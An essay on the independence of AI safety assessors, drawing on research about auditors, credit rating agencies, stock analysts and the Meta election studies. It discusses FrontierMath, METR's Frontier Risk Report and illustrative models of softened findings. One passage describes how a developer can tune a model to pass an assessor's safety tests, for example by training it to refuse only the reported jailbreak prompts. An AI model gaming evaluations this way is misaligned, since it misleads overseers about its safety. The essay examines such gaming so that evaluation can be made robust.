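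Other researchers studied the auditor's own decisions. *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive. Companies hate these warnings because they can make it much harder to raise money, so a compromised auditor should give fewer of them. The study found no significant link between the warnings and non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees. Most later work agrees. Of the 19 going-concern studies that Quick and colleagues list, ten found no link and four found fewer warnings where non-audit fees were high. The other five found effects only in particular circumstances.

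Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, compared the auditor fees, broken down by service, of companies that restated accounts from 1995 to 2000 with those of similar companies that did not. A company that restates its accounts admits that it published a mistake and that its auditor let it through. Quick and colleagues report that companies that bought more tax advice from their auditors had fewer restatements, while those that bought more services of an unspecified kind had more. They also report that fees for designing financial computer systems and for internal audit were not linked to restatements, although by the time the paper was published Congress had banned auditors from selling either service to their audit clients.

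All these studies used fees that companies had already paid, whereas DeAngelo's theory concerns an auditor's fear of losing future fees. In 2014 Causholli and colleagues therefore tested whether auditors had been more lenient towards companies that later bought more consulting. According to Quick and colleagues, those companies had larger discretionary accruals in the years before the 2002 reforms, and more often made their core business look profitable by relabelling ordinary costs as one-off items. The pattern disappeared after the reforms, and it never appeared in going-concern opinions or restatements. This is probably the best statistical evidence that the prospect of future income biases audits, though companies that were growing fast or changing their business might both need more consulting and have more unusual accounts.

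Quick and colleagues conclude that research does not clearly show that consulting makes audits worse, but that investors and shareholders mostly think it does. Frankel and colleagues found that share prices fell a little when companies disclosed unexpectedly high non-audit fees. Francis, who had written to the SEC, similarly concluded in *Are auditors compromised by nonaudit services?* (2006) that 40 years of research had produced no "smoking gun" linking consulting to failed audits, but that consulting could damage the appearance of independence. That damage is costly to a company if investors pay less for its shares because they do not trust its auditor.

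### Why the studies disagree

One difficulty is that nobody can directly observe the quality of an audit. Estimates of discretionary accruals depend on a model that may be wrong about an unusual company, and some managers adjust profits for honest reasons. Going-concern opinions and restatements are better evidence but rare. In Reynolds and Francis's sample, only 224 of the 2,439 struggling companies received a going-concern opinion. With so few cases, a study can easily miss a real effect, and Lim and Tan (2008), in *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality*, mention this as one explanation for findings of no link. Results differ even within one country on the same measure. Among British companies, Ferguson and colleagues found larger discretionary accruals where non-audit fees were high, while Antle and colleagues found smaller ones.

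Companies also choose how much consulting to buy from their auditors. Falaschetti and Orlando found that they decide how independent their auditors will be together with what other checks to place on managers. A company with a weak board might buy more consulting from its auditor and also manage its earnings more, without either causing the other. A company with a strong board might feel safe buying more consulting, which would hide any harm the consulting does.

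The most interesting explanation is that consulting may do good and harm at the same time. An auditor that has helped a company with its systems knows where the weak points are and may spot errors that a stranger would miss. Researchers call this knowledge spillover. DeAngelo's definition of audit quality has room for both effects. It is the probability that the auditor discovers a serious error and also reports it:

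quality = P(discovers the error) × P(reports it, once discovered)

Suppose an auditor that does no consulting finds 60% of serious errors and reports 90% of those, so it exposes 54% of all serious errors. A second auditor learns enough from consulting to find 75%, but the extra income makes it reluctant to report them, and it reports only 72% of those it finds. It also exposes 54%. A study that counts uncorrected errors would show no difference between the two auditors, although the second does not report more than a quarter of the serious errors it finds.

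There is some evidence that auditors learn things from consulting that improve their audits. Lim and Tan found that as non-audit fees rose, auditors who specialised in the client's industry became more likely to give going-concern warnings, while other auditors did not. Specialists are presumably better placed to use what they learn. De Simone and colleagues (2015), whom Quick and colleagues also review, found that companies that bought tax services from their auditors reported fewer serious weaknesses in their internal controls. They traced this to companies fixing their controls earlier, rather than to a cover-up. Several other studies also report favourable results for tax advice. It requires the auditor to go through the company's actual transactions, which may be why it helps the audit more than general consulting does.

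Frankel's team did not rule out such benefits, but argued that at the average company the auditor's incentive to give in outweighed them. That remains possible, but an average across services may not mean much if tax advice improves audits and other services make them worse.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress did not wait for the research to settle. The Senate investigators recommended in early July 2002 that auditors should do no consulting at all for the companies they audit. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law at the end of that month, was less strict. It bans an auditor from selling an audit client a list of services:

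- bookkeeping;
- designing financial information systems;
- valuations and actuarial work;
- outsourced internal audit;
- management and human resources functions;
- broking, investment advice and investment banking;
- legal services and expert work unrelated to the audit.

Most of the banned services would leave the auditor checking its own work, acting as a manager or advocating for the client. Auditors can still sell tax advice and other services that are not banned if the company's audit committee approves them in advance.

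The Act also made audit committees, whose members must be independent directors, responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. This weakens the threat central to DeAngelo's argument, because the executives whose figures the auditor checks no longer decide whether it keeps the job. The lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must hand over to colleagues after five years, which limits how close they can get to a client. Although Congress removed much of the consulting income, the firm can stay on indefinitely and the company still pays it for the audit.

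An audit committee's approval is a useful safeguard only if the committee is effective. Enron's committee formally reviewed Andersen's independence every year, but none of its members had ever telephoned Andersen directly. When Senator Susan Collins asked Jaedicke whether he had ever known auditors to come in and admit that they were too close to management, he replied, "They would not last very long if they did that." A 2014 study by Ling Lei Lisic, which Quick and colleagues include, suggests that the quality of the committee matters a good deal. Companies that bought tax services from their auditors managed their tax expenses more if the audit committee was weak and less if it was effective.

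Whether the bans worked is uncertain. Causholli's study is one of several that found a link between consulting and poor accounts before 2002 and a weaker link, or none, afterwards. That pattern would be expected if the bans had worked. But the Act also set up a public board to inspect auditors and made executives certify their accounts, and Enron's collapse had caused widespread alarm. Any of these could have made auditors stricter. By contrast, Clive Lennox found in 2016 that companies whose auditors sold them fewer tax services under tighter rules did not have fewer misstatements afterwards.

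### Assessors who take no fee

METR takes no money from AI companies, so it has no audit or consulting fee to lose. But DeAngelo's argument can apply even without a fee, if an examiner puts effort into one client, benefits only if the relationship continues, and can be dropped by the client. METR has spent five reviews learning how Anthropic's models and staff work, and it would lose much of the value of that knowledge if Anthropic ended its access. The audit studies can't show whether hope of future access softens a report as hope of future fees might, because their auditors were all paid.

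The protection of having many clients is weaker in AI. The average Big Five office in the study by Reynolds and Francis audited 13.5 public companies, whereas METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered four developers, and there are few others to add. An assessor that falls out with one of them loses a large share of the developers it could assess. METR's donors may partly make up for this. They are paying for credible findings and would presumably stop if METR were caught distorting them, much as an auditor's other clients leave when people stop trusting its audits. The fear of lawsuits, which Reynolds and Francis thought made auditors strict with big clients, has no obvious equivalent for an assessor that tells readers it is not providing formal oversight.

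An audit firm learns about its client by consulting for it, whereas METR learns mainly from the documents, models and interviews it needs for its review anyway, and makes its recommendations at the end. METR could stop giving advice and keep most of this knowledge, as long as developers kept giving it access. This would be harder for government testers. When the UK AI Security Institute breaks an OpenAI safeguard, reports how and then attacks the repaired version, it learns what the safeguard can withstand by helping OpenAI improve it. A ban on advice modelled on Sarbanes-Oxley would therefore deprive the Institute of much more knowledge than it would METR.

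The audit evidence applies most directly to assessors that charge, such as Apollo Research and Accenture. It would apply even more closely to a firm that evaluated a developer and also sold it other services.

AI safety assessment has no comparable data. Researchers could study auditors because thousands of companies had to publish what they paid their auditors, and enough accounts later proved wrong for researchers to count the failures. METR's list of model evaluation reports since 2023 has fifteen entries, and METR does not put a value on the free tokens it receives. Nobody could run the Frankel test on this data, so the lack of statistical evidence against AI assessors is little reason to think they are independent.

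## What happened when rating agencies advised the issuers they rated

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Agencies used to sell their ratings to investors, but people who had not paid could easily learn them. In the late 1960s and early 1970s the leading agencies therefore began to charge the issuer, the company or bank that sells the bond. According to Bush's *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies*, this issuer-pays arrangement also let the agencies use non-public information. AI assessors have accepted a similar bargain, since much of what they need to see belongs to the developers they judge.

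A rating agency that depends on issuers' fees has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor who fears losing a client. But a rating can be too high even when the agency isn't lenient. If the agency explains how to get a good rating, the issuer can design a bond that earns it without being as safe as the rating implies.

### How an issuer works towards a rating

This is easiest with structured bonds. A bank pools many loans, such as mortgages, and sells investors the right to the repayments in slices called tranches. If borrowers stop paying, the holders of the bottom tranche bear the losses first, and the holders of the top tranche lose money only when the tranches below are worthless. The top tranche usually has the highest rating, AAA. The bank wants this tranche to be as large as possible because investors accept the lowest interest on it.

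A bank can swap loans in and out of a pool to suit a rating agency, whereas an ordinary company can't easily remake itself. The SEC described how this works when it wrote new rules for rating agencies in 2009. Agencies generally let issuers use their computer models, so a bank can try out possible pools before it submits one. The agency runs the submitted pool through the model, tells the bank the result and may explain which features of the loans produced it. The bank then adjusts the pool, and the agency runs it again.

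According to a 2008 SEC document quoted in *Structured debt ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015), the agency typically gets paid only if it issues the rating, though it sometimes receives a smaller fee if the deal falls through. A bank that dislikes the result can take its business to a more generous agency, a practice called rating shopping.

Suppose a bank has $60 million of ordinary mortgages, which would lose 10% of their value in a severe recession, and $40 million of risky ones, which would lose 30%. The total loss would be $18 million out of $100 million. If the agency gives AAA only to a tranche that would lose nothing in such a recession, the top tranche can be at most $82 million. The bank wants $85 million, so it has to get the loss in the agency's model down to $15 million.

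The bank can do this by replacing $15 million of the risky loans with ordinary ones. But if it has noticed that the model treats every borrower with a credit score of at least 660 as ordinary, it could instead buy $15 million of loans to people who score 661 but have no savings. In a recession these loans would lose 28%, but the model assumes 10%.

| Pool | Loss in the model | Real loss | Real loss to holders of an $85 million top tranche |
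|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $18m | $18m | $3m |
| With more ordinary loans | $15m | $15m | $0 |
| With loans just above the cut-off | $15m | $17.7m | $2.7m |

Both new pools get their AAA rating without anyone at the agency doing the bank a favour. But using loans just above the cut-off reduces the modelled loss by $3 million and the real loss by only $300,000. A bank that can test many drafts is more likely to find a gap like this between modelled and real losses. It also has no reason to keep improving the pool once the modelled loss falls to $15 million, so investors have no margin of safety if the model is wrong.

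### What went wrong in the mortgage boom

In 2007 and 2008 the agencies downgraded thousands of structured bonds, some by as many as ten steps. SEC staff examined the three largest agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, and in 2008 the SEC announced that the examiners had found shortcomings in how each produced its ratings and that all three had agreed to broad reforms. The examiners' report criticised the agencies for often failing to record why they departed from their models' results. It also quoted an analyst who said of a deal that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it", despite thinking that a model missed half the deal's risk.

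In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) studied 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) rated by one leading agency. CDOs are structured bonds whose pools often contain other bonds. For each CDO, they compared the size of the AAA tranche that the agency approved with the size that its main model supported. In a draft of the paper, they reported that the approved tranches were 12.1% larger on average.

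Agencies can have good reasons to overrule a model, but Griffin and Tang found that the likely ones explained little of the agency's adjustments. The agency made its largest adjustments where its model supported the smallest AAA tranches, and the CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. These were failures of the agency's own judgement. Hiding the model from issuers would not have prevented them, because an issuer that had tuned its CDO perfectly to the model would not have needed an adjustment.

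Competition between the agencies probably inflated ratings further. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. If issuers had simply shopped for the most lenient agency, the tranches with two ratings should have been safer, because they had satisfied both agencies. The paper also found that an agency adjusted its ratings upwards when its competitor used more lenient assumptions. The agencies seem to have relaxed their standards to compete with each other.

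Efing and Hau asked whether agencies favored their best customers. A big customer might sell safer bonds, so they used differences in how much work the same bank gave each agency. From 1999 to 2011, for example, Bank of America gave S&P 76% more of this work than Fitch, while Royal Bank of Scotland gave both about the same. The main sample was 1,404 pairs of a deal and an agency that rated it. Most of the deals were European. They allowed for differences in the deals' risk, including how many of the loans soon fell behind on payments.

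To compare whole deals, they translated the ratings into the extra interest that investors usually demand for bonds with those ratings. When an agency's business with an issuer was one standard deviation higher, its ratings implied 41% less extra interest. That was about 0.04 percentage points on an average deal, or roughly $800,000 a year on a $2 billion deal. The effect was larger for complicated deals and in the boom years of 2004 to 2006. The causation could partly run the other way, because banks may give more work to an agency that has already been generous to them. Investors would get a misleading rating in either case.

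### Agencies that also sold consulting

Efing and Hau studied how much rating work an agency got and did not measure advice. Agencies also sell advice separately. In 1997 S&P began to offer companies an opinion on how a planned merger or other change would affect their ratings. In 2001 Fitch's chief executive, Robin Monro-Davies, said Fitch had not done the same because once an agency has promised a company a triple-A, "it becomes more difficult to change your mind afterwards". Fitch began to sell a similar service the next year.

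Outsiders usually can't see which companies buy other services from their rating agencies, but in 2010 India's market regulator made the agencies disclose it. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, used these disclosures to study 7,083 Indian companies, 473 of which bought services such as risk-management consulting from an agency that rated them. These customers were rated about three notches (steps on the rating scale, such as from A to A+) higher than other companies in the same industry.

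Most of this gap arose because stronger companies bought more consulting, not because of favouritism. Baghai and Becker therefore compared the ratings that different agencies gave the same company in the same year. An agency that sold the company consulting rated it about 0.3 notches higher than the others did. The difference was about one notch when the agencies disagreed about a company and at least one rated it just below an important threshold. One such threshold in India was AA-, because insurers in the pension business could not buy company bonds rated below it. Baghai and Becker advise caution about the larger figure, because they selected those companies partly by their ratings.

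If the consultants had learned something good about the company that other agencies had missed, it should have been no more likely to default than others with the same rating. Baghai and Becker found that consulting customers had a default rate about one percentage point higher over the following year, when the average for the whole sample was 3.8%. For companies with low ratings the difference was about 12 points, but this estimate is based on fewer than 50 observations of consulting customers.

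This is stronger evidence than most of the audit studies provide, because a default shows fairly directly that a borrower was risky. It also suggests that separating advisers from assessors within one organisation may not be enough, since the Indian agencies provided consulting through separate subsidiaries and had firewalls between consulting and rating.

Baghai and Becker could not tell whether the agencies had favoured their customers or the customers had learned from the consultants how to exploit weaknesses in the rating models. Consulting fees from the previous year predicted a company's rating better than fees from the current year did, but this fits both explanations. They thought the question distracted from the poor quality of the ratings, but the answer matters for choosing a remedy. If a public body assigned the raters, the agencies would have less reason to favour their customers,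 but a company that knew a model's weaknesses could still exploit them.

Proxy advisers, which tell investors how to vote at company meetings, have a similar conflict. The largest, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), scores companies on their governance, and its subsidiary sells companies advice on it. Tao Li's *Outsourcing Corporate Governance* (*Management Science*, 2018) found that ISS's voting advice became less favourable to companies' managers when a new competitor, Glass Lewis, entered the market. Competition seems to have made ISS stricter but the rating agencies laxer, probably because Glass Lewis competed for investors' money while the rating agencies competed for issuers' money.

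### The bans on rating one's own advice

Under the SEC's 2009 rules, an agency may not rate a company or bond if the agency or an affiliate has recommended changes to its structure, assets, liabilities or activities. Some commenters on the proposal wanted agencies to disclose and manage the conflict instead, or to rely on firewalls. The SEC disagreed. An affiliate that sells advice on getting a rating does well only if its customers get the rating, and the SEC expected this to put pressure on the analysts even with a firewall in place.

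The ban still allows a great deal of feedback. An agency may tell a bank that its pool has too many loans from one region to get the rating it wants, but not how to change the mix of loans. The bank has to work that out itself and submit the new pool, which the agency must treat as a new deal. In the invented example above, the agency could tell the bank that low credit scores caused much of the $18 million loss. The bank could then use its own copy of the model to find that a score of 660 changed the result.

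The SEC knew that issuers would use feedback in this way. But it thought that the market could judge agencies' methods better if those methods were open, and that banks unable to make changes during the rating process might be left with bonds nobody wanted. It also hoped the ban would encourage agencies to publish more about their models, leaving less to explain in private. Information that investors can use to check a rating can also help issuers find the model's weak points. Baghai and Becker doubt that the ban changes much, because it is hard to distinguish a forbidden recommendation from acceptable feedback.

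The SEC also dealt with some of the other problems. It now requires agencies to record why a structured bond's rating differs materially from the result of a model that played a substantial part in it, although the agencies decide what counts as material. It also bars people who determine ratings or design the rating methods from negotiating fees.

In 2009 the European Union adopted Regulation 1060/2009, which bars a rating agency from advising a company it rates on that company's structure, assets, liabilities or activities. The agency's analysts also may not suggest, even informally, how to design a structured bond that the agency expects to rate. The agency may still sell "ancillary services", such as market forecasts, as long as they create no conflict of interest with its ratings. Here too, a detailed explanation of why a draft fell short can help an issuer almost as much as a suggestion.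 Neither the American nor the European ban covers all other business with a rated company, so an agency can still have a reason to please a good customer.

The SEC's distinction would be awkward in AI. Under an equivalent rule, METR could still have told Anthropic that the lowest answer in its staff survey was too coarse, but recommending "<1%" might have stopped METR from reviewing the next survey. Anthropic could easily have worked out the recommendation from the criticism.

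### Feedback on AI tests

An AI developer can respond to feedback in the same two ways as the bank. Suppose an assessor finds 20 prompts that get a model to give dangerous help and sends them to the developer. The developer might fix the underlying weakness, or it might train the model to refuse only those prompts and others very like them. If the assessor repeats its test, the model will pass either way. To find out which the developer did, the assessor needs new prompts that exploit the same weakness. The UK AI Security Institute's repeated attacks on OpenAI's safeguards were useful for this reason. It is harder for a developer to prepare for attacks nobody has thought of yet than for a fixed list of questions.

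Developers also have less to gain from a particular result than banks do, because no assessor gives AI models a grade that makes it cheaper to borrow money. But developers' own policies often require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability, so a developer may want its model to score just below that level. If governments or customers required a pass from an outside assessor, developers would have much more reason to tune their models to the assessor's tests.

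The best-known dispute about a developer's access to a test concerned mathematics rather than safety. In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of very difficult, unpublished maths problems. In December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had supported FrontierMath. In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's funding. Epoch then confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions.

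Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director at the time, admitted that Epoch should have been more open. Besiroglu said Epoch had not been free to disclose the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

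Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, denied that the company had trained o3 on FrontierMath or on any data aimed at it. McAleese said OpenAI had downloaded the problems long after it settled the training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing which version to announce. The second point matters because a developer can tune to a test without training on it, by trying several versions of a model and announcing the one with the highest score, much as a bank can try several pools. If McAleese's account is right, OpenAI did neither, but outsiders had no way to check.

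Epoch later said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch was preparing a group of 50 for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Withholding those solutions gives Epoch a way to look for tuning. A developer may have trained on the problems whose solutions it has seen if its model does much better on them than on equally hard problems whose solutions it hasn't seen.

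In April 2025 Epoch tested the publicly released version of o3, which solved only about 10% of the problems. This does not show that OpenAI had cheated, because OpenAI had tested a different version in December, may have let it use more computing power, and had used a different selection of problems.

Epoch does little harm by keeping some solutions secret, because nobody is in danger while a maths problem stays unsolved. But a safety tester who has found a way past a model's safeguards can't responsibly keep it secret just to have a fresh test for next time.

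## How reliance on future access can soften findings

An assessor that takes no money from a developer can still have a reason to soften its findings, because it will want access to the developer's next model. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers take part in evaluations voluntarily, so assessors may feel an unspoken pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize future access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that independent evaluation now relies on the goodwill of a few companies.

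An assessor under this pressure might soften a finding by leaving it out or wording it more mildly than the evidence warrants. It might agree to study a narrower question, so that everything it publishes is true but nobody has examined the awkward part. Or it might publish the whole finding too late to influence the decision it concerns. Softening is the hardest of these for outsiders to detect, because they would need to know what the assessor really thought.

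### When it pays to stay quiet

Suppose an assessor has discovered something that the developer would rather keep private. Let B be the value the assessor puts on publishing it, V the value of its future access to that developer, and p the amount by which publication raises the chance of losing that access. If the assessor considers nothing else, it publishes when

B > pV

Suppose V, the value of future access to the assessor, is 100, and p, the chance that publishing a finding ends that access, is 10%. The expected loss from publishing is then 10, so the assessor publishes a finding worth 25 but leaves out one worth 6.

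This can happen even if the assessor is unselfish, because V could consist entirely of the public good the assessor expects to do with its access. A charity might drop a minor criticism this year so that it can still examine a more dangerous model next year, and its staff could sincerely believe that this is the responsible choice.

This calculation should usually favor publishing serious findings, because B is large. The assessor is more likely to drop small ones, such as a careless procedure or an evasive answer from a manager, but these omissions can add up. Suppose ten findings are worth 6 each, or 60 together. If publishing all ten would raise the chance of losing access by 30 percentage points, the expected loss is only 30, and the assessor should publish them. But an assessor that considers them one at a time, with an expected loss of 10 each, would publish none of them.

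An assessor has less to lose from offending one developer when its access is spread across many. Suppose its access to all developers is worth 400 in total. With four developers, access to each is worth 100, as above. With 20, access to each is worth only 20, and the expected loss from offending one falls from 10 to 2. DeAngelo similarly argues that an audit firm with many clients can risk upsetting one of them. However, developers may watch how an assessor treats their competitors. If a critical report on one of the four also made each of the other three 6 percentage points more likely to shut the assessor out, the expected loss would rise from 10 to 28, and the assessor would leave out even the finding worth 25.

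A developer that can easily find another assessor loses little by dropping its current one, so p, the probability that it does so, might be 30%. If nobody else could do the work, p might be 2%.

A legal right of access would reduce p to zero if it covered everything the assessor needed, but it would probably cover less. Suppose it guarantees access to models and documents, worth 70, but can't make the developer's staff helpful, worth the other 30. Being unhelpful is easier and less noticeable than shutting an assessor out, so p for this part might be 30%. The expected loss would then be 9, almost as high as without the law.

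| Situation | p | V at risk | Expected cost | Publishes finding worth 6? | Publishes finding worth 25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four developers | 10% | 100 | 10 | No | Yes |
| Twenty developers | 10% | 20 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Assessor easy to replace | 30% | 100 | 30 | No | No |
| Assessor hard to replace | 2% | 100 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Full legal right of access | 0% | 100 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Legal right to models and documents only | 30% | 30 | 9 | No | Yes |

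The formula leaves out the assessor's reputation. If people learn that an assessor suppressed a finding, they will trust it less and its donors may leave. With a 5% chance of exposure and a reputation worth 200, staying quiet also has an expected loss of 10, which offsets the loss from publishing in the first row of the table. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that outsiders can see which evaluators are hard-hitting and companies find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. Published evidence also makes a suppressed finding more likely to be exposed, which raises the expected loss from staying quiet.

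The formula also leaves out the harm retaliation does to the developer. A company that drops an assessor just after a critical report looks as though it has something to hide, which should lower p. Anthropic made dropping METR more damaging to itself in October 2026 by announcing METR's new access and promising that METR would publish its results. But Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators in the same announcement, and said it was in early discussions with several other organisations. If these organisations can do similar work, METR will be easier to replace.

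All these numbers are invented, and nobody has measured p for an AI developer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites earlier work warning that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, but it gives no figure for how often this happens. Researchers in finance have come closer to measuring it.

### Stock analysts and company managers

A stock analyst forecasts a company's profits and recommends whether investors should buy or sell its shares. The company's managers know things that would improve the forecast, and they can decide which analysts' calls to return.

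Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, examined whether managers tell critical analysts less. They couldn't listen to private conversations, so they measured forecast accuracy instead, reasoning that an analyst who gets more information from managers should become more accurate relative to other analysts. They compared each analyst's relative accuracy before and after a recommendation, using roughly 20,000 recommendations issued between September 1993 and June 2002. Accuracy improved significantly more for analysts who had upgraded a company than for those who had downgraded one. A further test, based on how often analysts issued forecasts on their own rather than together with others, gave consistent results.

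In October 2000 a new SEC rule, Regulation Fair Disclosure, barred companies from giving important information only to selected analysts. Chen and Matsumoto found the difference in accuracy before the rule but not after it. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to protect assessors by law, but their data covered less than two years after the rule, so they could have missed a smaller effect. In the University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006), Matsumoto said managers could shut out an analyst by barring the analyst from meetings, cancelling appointments, ignoring phone calls and refusing to take questions on conference calls.

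Managers could still do the last of these under the new rule. When companies hold conference calls to discuss their results, managers choose which analysts ask questions. Everyone hears the answer, but it may be most useful to the analyst who asked, because it can fill a gap in their research. Mayew (2008), in *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls*, studied transcripts of calls held after the rule took effect. The more favourable an analyst's current recommendation was, the more likely the analyst was to ask a question. Analysts who downgraded a company took part less afterwards, but only if they lacked prestige, which fits the idea that an assessor is safer when it is hard to replace.

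Access to managers also remained valuable. *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research* (2014) studied brokers that hosted conferences where investors could meet companies' managers. Analysts at these brokers made more accurate and timely forecasts than analysts at other brokers, and share prices reacted more strongly when they changed a recommendation on a company whose managers had attended.

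These studies do not prove that managers punished every critic. A transcript shows who asked a question but not who tried to, and enthusiastic analysts may try more often. More importantly, the studies measured how managers treated analysts after a recommendation, not whether analysts softened their recommendations in advance. Matsumoto thought analysts who expected to lose information might be less inclined to publish a negative report, which is plausible but remains an inference.

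A company can also keep bad news quiet by choosing which analysts get to ask questions, even if none of them soften their views. *Casting Conference Calls* found that companies which mostly called on optimistic analysts tended to have more disappointing results afterwards and to restate their accounts more often. Investors who traded on the pattern could have earned up to 1.49% a month in abnormal returns. An earlier draft, *Playing Favorites*, gives the example of Sealed Air, which had 11 analysts covering it in April 2007 but let only a select few take part in its call. A company probably has most reason to choose friendly questioners when it knows that bad news is coming. An AI developer could similarly invite assessors to examine the risks it has handled best, and even candid reports would then give the public too favourable a picture.

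### The Meta election studies

In 2020 Meta agreed to let outside academics study how its platforms Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US presidential election. Meta paid for the research, but the academics accepted no money from the company. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) states that the academics had full operational and intellectual independence.

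Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the project from June 2020. He sat in on more than 500 hours of meetings, including 350 online meetings and two days of meetings in person, interviewed people on both sides in 41 interviews, and read e-mails and drafts. In his *Science* article "Independence by permission", he concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy but that the project was not a model for future collaborations, because the academics had been independent only with Meta's permission.

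In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Hendrix (2023) asked Wagner to explain this distinction. The academics had the final say over the design of the studies, the interpretation of the results and the framing of the papers. But Meta could refuse requests for legal reasons or to protect users' privacy, and it would not let the academics design and test new Facebook features. It also kept the raw data on individual users. The academics could check the code and watch Meta's researchers run an analysis on a shared screen, but they couldn't work with the data on their own computers.

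One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, one of the academics said it would have been nice to have that data, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have done it. The academic objected that Meta had said no, and the researcher said another team was using different kinds of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. By contrast, Wagner found that Meta's researchers readily offered suggestions about methods.

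Meta also influenced which results came out first. The project planned 17 papers, and Meta's researchers recommended starting with experiments in which some users deactivated their accounts or had their feeds changed. They expected these experiments to show the smallest effects. The first four papers appeared in July 2023, and many headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for political polarisation. Meta's researchers may have had innocent reasons for recommending this order, since the experiments were the easiest studies to analyse and a leading journal was more likely to accept them. The academics agreed to the order, though they could have begun with a broad description of the information on Facebook, which would have taken longer. Wagner, quoted by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wrote that Meta had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers".

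The papers were also about two years late. According to Ingram, the team first planned to release them in the summer of 2021 but postponed several times. The lead researchers said the data took much longer to sort and analyse than expected, and the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021 extended the project. Wagner thought the delay made the findings less likely to lead to major changes on the platforms before the 2024 election. There is no evidence that Meta caused the delay to avoid criticism.

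Wagner did not report that the academics had toned down any result to please Meta, and some of them were longtime critics of the company. The lead academics resisted Meta at least once, objecting strongly when it wanted to publish a statement by Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, about the findings before the papers came out. Meta waited, but when the statement appeared, *Science* and Wagner both thought it claimed too much.

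This experience may be too reassuring about AI assessors. A professor can build a career without working with Meta again, but METR plans to examine the same few developers repeatedly, so it has more to lose from a quarrel. In both cases, outsiders can do little without permission. *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research* points out that researchers in other industries can often produce their own data, but social media companies have exclusive control of theirs. AI developers have the same control over their unreleased models.

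### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 is unusual because METR itself described how its need for access had affected its work. The report followed a plan, announced in METR's *November 2025 progress report*, to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into public reports on the industry.

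The pilot covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought. They also gave METR unpublished information about what the models could do, how fast AI inside the company was improving, and how staff used and monitored it. METR combined this with its own tests of public models and with published documents.

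METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its unpublished information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR had needed a company's approval to publish under some earlier agreements, but not this time. As a courtesy, it sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date, and it made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

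The agreements also let a company leave the pilot for any reason, without METR telling the public, at any time before it had approved the use of any unpublished information. A company could therefore have read its private report, disliked it and left. This makes retaliation much less risky for the company, because people can't criticise it for leaving if they don't know it took part. All four named companies stayed, but the terms would have allowed a fifth to leave without public disclosure.

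Companies could also redact or anonymise any unpublished information about themselves. In its redaction summary statement, METR wrote that no developer had removed information important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. But METR noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it called subjective. It admitted that the published text lacked some interesting details that had supported its main claims, and that it had not noted these omissions individually.

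METR explained that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies. This influenced its decision to offer the silent exit and smaller decisions, such as setting "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out criticism of a company that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. It also tried not to invite conspicuous comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety.

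METR replied to this concern that it still stood by its claims and conclusions. It had never presented the pilot as a way to hold companies firmly to account, and it wanted future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public. It also considered the pilot an excellent step forward because the companies had given it more information and more editorial freedom than in earlier work.

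The reply is fairly convincing about the main conclusion. METR was assessing a risk across the industry, and a few marginal claims about individual companies would probably not have changed the result. Careful authors also leave out claims they can't defend. But METR did not say whether it had held flattering claims to the same standard. If it kept weak claims that made companies look good and dropped equally weak ones that made them look bad, the report would favour the companies even though METR could justify every omission.

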